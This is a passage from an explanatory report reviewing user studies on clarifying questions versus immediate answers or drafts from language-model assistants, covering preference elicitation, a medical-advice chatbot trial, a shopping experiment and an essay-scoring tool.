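In both experiments, the researchers knew how good each question was before showing it, but a working system doesn't. Zou and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict whether a person would click an answer. It was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for always predicting no click. Without data on how long the person's mouse had hovered over the previous question, accuracy fell to 52 percent. How someone treats one question therefore seems to help predict whether they will answer another.

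### Answering questions instead of writing instructions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared asking people questions with having them describe what they wanted, in an experiment with 388 people and GPT-4. Each person dealt with one subject: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

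Some people wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Others spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented cases for them to judge. Afterwards, each person judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgments from what the person had told it.

GPT-4 made better predictions from people's answers to its questions than from paragraphs they wrote in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than paragraphs on all three subjects, though the difference on the stolen bread could have been due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and yes-or-no questions and cases to judge were especially easy.

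Asking people to describe their rules in a paragraph can fail because they don't always know them. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4's predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with these paragraphs than with no information. A concrete case gave people something to react to, as a sample book does at a library desk.

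Each combination of method and subject had only 20 to 30 people. The task also suits questions unusually well, because five minutes of answers can guide any number of later decisions, while someone with a single query gets only one result from answering. The experiment is good evidence that answering questions can be easier than writing full instructions, but it provides little evidence about whether people would prefer questions to an immediate answer.

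### Chatbots and medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read about a patient's symptoms, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

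Some people used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each model the complete scenarios directly.

| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the complete scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
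| Person, after the conversation | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 percent of the others did. The models alone chose the right course of action 56 percent of the time on average, but people using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, which was no better than people without them.

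One cause is that people leave out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message described only part of the problem. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. All of these people had the full scenario to work from and could have copied the details they left out.

But omissions probably account for less than half of the gap. On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified fell by about 26 percentage points between the model alone and the model in conversation, then by at least 34 more between the conversation and the person's answer. Missing symptoms mainly affected the first drop, and they were not its only cause. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be responsible, and in two conversations the model focused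 on a minor detail, in one case the words "Saudi Arabia". When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second fall happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. People listed 1.3, of which 39 percent were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Asking about symptoms would not have solved this problem, though fuller information might have led the models to make fewer wrong suggestions.

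The trial did not include a chatbot trained or instructed to ask about missing symptoms, so it can't show how much of the first fall such questions would reverse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more or explain better. The trial supports the earlier doubts about simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with language models playing patients, scores were higher and only weakly related to the human results.

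### What too many questions cost

Asking too many questions can waste users' time and effort, make them give up, intrude on matters they would rather keep private, and confront them with questions they can't answer. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, measured several of these effects in a shopping experiment. Each participant read a product description, which then disappeared. To find the product again, they answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether a particular word was relevant to it. The system showed the best matches after every answer, and participants could stop at any time.

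In one version, the system used the correct answer to each question, even when people answered incorrectly. In the other, which had different participants, it used the answers people gave.

| | System used correct answers | System used people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Time per question, average | 7.1 s | 6.2 s |
| "Not sure" | 9.6% | 9.5% |
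| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Seven seconds is not long for one question, but at these rates people spent about 80 seconds per product in the first version and more than two minutes in the second. Wrong answers probably explain most of the difference, because they sent the system after the wrong products and led to more questions. In the earlier formula, they reduce the benefit of asking and also increase the burden on the user. Many benchmarks with simulated users assume that every answer is right, although roughly one in four answers here was wrong or "not sure".

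These figures probably overstate people's patience and knowledge. The participants were paid, had a good record on the site that recruited them, and had read the description moments before. A real shopper may not know exactly what they want. But the questions followed a fixed template, and a present-day assistant could word them better and ask fewer.

The evidence on effort is less worrying. People in Li and colleagues' GATE experiment mostly found answering questions no harder than writing instructions. But people in CollabLLM's trial took longest with the assistant that had only been told to ask questions. Ratings of effort also leave out the delay an interruption can cause. If an agent asks a yes-or-no question just after the user has gone to lunch, it may wait an hour for an answer that takes seven seconds to give.

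The shopping experiment recorded why people stopped, but did not measure how many would leave a free service because of an unwanted question. Few library chat users openly complained about being asked, but some may have left without complaining.

Intrusion is the least studied of these drawbacks. None of these experiments measured whether people found a question too personal, and questions about shopping or a trip to Bellevue rarely are. Shaikh and colleagues warn that clarifying questions may lead people to disclose sensitive information unintentionally. The risk is presumably greatest when a system asks why someone wants to know about matters such as health or divorce, where knowing the reason could also help most.

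### Asking first or showing a draft

A system can also produce something quickly and let the user correct it. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) compared roughly these two approaches in an exploratory study. People described qualities they valued in student essays, such as originality, and the system wrote small programs to score essays for those qualities.

One version, AttriFy, estimated how many different things a description could mean. If the description was very vague, it asked questions before proposing a program. The other version proposed programs at every step, and people could accept them, reject them or ask for changes. Thirty-two people used each version for 15 minutes.

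People rated the two versions about equally for helping them express what they meant and for giving them control. Effort scores were also nearly identical, at 43.3 and 43.1 out of 100. Twelve people preferred AttriFy, 16 preferred the other version and four had no preference, but most chose whichever they had used second. With AttriFy, people accepted an average of 7.8 programs, compared with 10.2 with the other version, and fewer of them were near-duplicates.

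The version that proposed programs at every step could also ask questions in conversation, so the comparison did not fully separate asking from proposing. One participant praised it for breaking "voice" into parts such as sensory details. Still, the results provide no evidence that asking first was much better or much more tiresome.

Reactions to AttriFy's questions varied widely. One participant said that a question about clarity had made them think harder about what makes a narrative essay captivating. Another complained that AttriFy got stuck on whether they preferred ambiguity or no loose ends, which they did not care about. A third felt they were running into its "fundamental absence of taste" after it repeatedly asked them to explain how to tell that an essay is good.

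Users' answers also didn't reliably make their descriptions more precise. By AttriFy's estimate, vagueness rose after 46 percent of replies and fell after 48 percent. One person first asked for strong reasoning, then added empirical evidence, credible sources and the integration of findings, and the estimated vagueness rose with each addition. People often discover more requirements while explaining the first.

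It is also hard to tell when a description is vague enough to need a question. In a preliminary study with 62 people, Holter and colleagues found that descriptions rated vaguer on average also drew more varied interpretations. But individuals often disagreed about how vague a description was, so they may also disagree about whether a question is necessary.

A draft helps only if the user can see what is wrong with it. In the AttriFy study, people accepted about 90 percent of the programs in both versions. Yet when the researchers ran the programs on 200 essays, 38 percent of the programs gave more than half the essays a score of zero. Some qualities may be that rare, but most of the programs only checked for words on a fixed list, and people had probably approved many that did not measure what they had in mind. In the medical trial, people similarly saw correct suggestions but could not pick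 them out.

A draft has clear advantages when people can judge a result quickly. A poor question did the web searchers little harm because they could ignore it and read the results. An assistant can give users the same option by providing its best answer and adding one question about the detail most likely to change it.

A draft is also safer when a mistake can be undone. Anthropic reports that Claude classified only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through the company's public interface as irreversible. By that estimate, users can still correct most wrong guesses. An agent can't take back an email to a customer, so it needs to ask before sending one if it is unsure what the email should say.
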